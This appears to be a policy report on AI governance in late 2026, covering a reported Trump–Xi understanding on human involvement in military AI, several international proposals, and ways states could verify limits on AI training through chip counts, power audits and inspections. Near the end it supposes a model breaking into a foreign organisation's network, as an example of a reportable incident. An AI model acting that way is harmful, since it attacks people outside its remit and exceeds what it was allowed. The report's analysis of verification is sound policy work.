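The evidence for the November understanding on military AI is one side's spoken account. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. The narrower second version could allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small attack. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans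 in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

China's official account is broader and commits China to less. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention a military agreement. Bessent may have described a real private understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish. But there is a small precedent for caution, because in September the White House reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and the Chinese text issued the next day still called it AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing.

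### Wider agreements and proposals

Other governments have tried to involve more countries. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

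Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency.

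Both proposals face American opposition. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump took the same position in Shenzhen. The US government may find an exchange of incident alerts easier to accept than an inspection body.

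### How states could check a limit on AI

A limit on frontier AI would do little to reassure a rival that could not verify compliance. Most verification proposals start with chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track researchers' ideas.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
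| Satellite images, supplier records and news reports | Large undeclared data centres | What the chips are computing | Little that it could not already find out |
| Counting chips by their identifiers | Chips missing from a declared site | Undeclared sites | The country's computing power |
| Measuring electricity use | Many extra chips | A few extra chips | How busy the site is |
| Inspectors and cameras | Hidden rooms, tampering and removed chips | Prohibited software on permitted chips | The building's layout and weak points |
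| Monitoring how chips are used | Large prohibited training runs | Training disguised as permitted work | Possibly training methods |
| Shared evaluations | Dangerous abilities in a model the developer supplies | Secret models, and abilities the tests fail to reveal | The model's strengths and the tester's worries |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains how inspectors could compare a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. A site that declares 40,000 chips, each using 2 kilowatts including cooling, should draw about 80 megawatts at full load. If it draws 100 megawatts, the extra 20 could power 10,000 undeclared chips. At the speed assumed earlier for Blackwell chips, these could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months.

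Inspectors would notice an excess that large. But if their estimate could be wrong by 5 percent, an operator could hide 2,000 chips, which could complete the same run in about 21 months. The operator could hide more by leaving declared chips idle, so inspectors would also have to know how hard the declared chips were working.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency for inspections inside data centres. Inspectors would check a data centre's design for hidden rooms and install cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. These measures would fail if developers learned to train powerful models on thousands of scattered consumer devices, because inspectors would have no central site to visit.

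Distinguishing training from ordinary use is harder, since the same chips do both. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes slowing the connections between chips. This would obstruct large training runs more than everyday use, because chips training a large model must constantly exchange data, while small groups of chips can answer users' questions separately. But developers now do much of their training by having a model generate and grade its own answers, which looks more like ordinary use. The draft would require operators to switch off the chips where inspectors could not rule out prohibited training.

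Inspections are risky for the country that accepts them. An inspector who learns a data centre's layout also learns where to sabotage it, and one who sees how engineers use the chips might pick up their methods. The Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections for much of the Cold War. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the first arms control agreements of the 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and spying. It proposes trial audits of data centres as a later step, after governments have become used to sharing information.

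Shared evaluations raise the same problem for models. When British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, Moonshot was about to publish it anyway, but a government would be far more reluctant to give a rival a secret model. The two sides could exchange tests instead. Each would run the other's test on its own models and report only whether any had crossed an agreed threshold, but each would have to trust the other to test its best model and report honestly. Each side's choice of tests would also reveal what it feared most, which is an attention hazard.

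### Which promises a rival could verify today

A promise not to build very large new data centres would be the easiest to verify, because satellites and supplier records can reveal construction without the other side's permission. Inspectors could also count chips at declared sites or confirm that operators had switched them off. The tools for these inspections largely exist, but the United States and China have not agreed to let each other's inspectors in, and a count would miss undeclared chips. A limit on the size of training runs would be much harder to enforce, because nobody has shown that inspectors can reliably identify prohibited training without exposing a developer's secrets.

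A rival cannot verify compliance with the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons or the understanding that Bessent described, because compliance depends on software and procedures inside secret command systems. Even an honest government could claim that a human was involved when an officer had taken only a few seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

Incident notices fall between these extremes. Neither government could be sure that the other had reported every accident in its own laboratories. But if a model broke into a foreign organisation's network, the victim's logs would provide evidence that the model's home country did not control. Washington and Beijing could therefore start by defining such break-ins as incidents and setting a deadline for reporting them through the channel they have already agreed to create.
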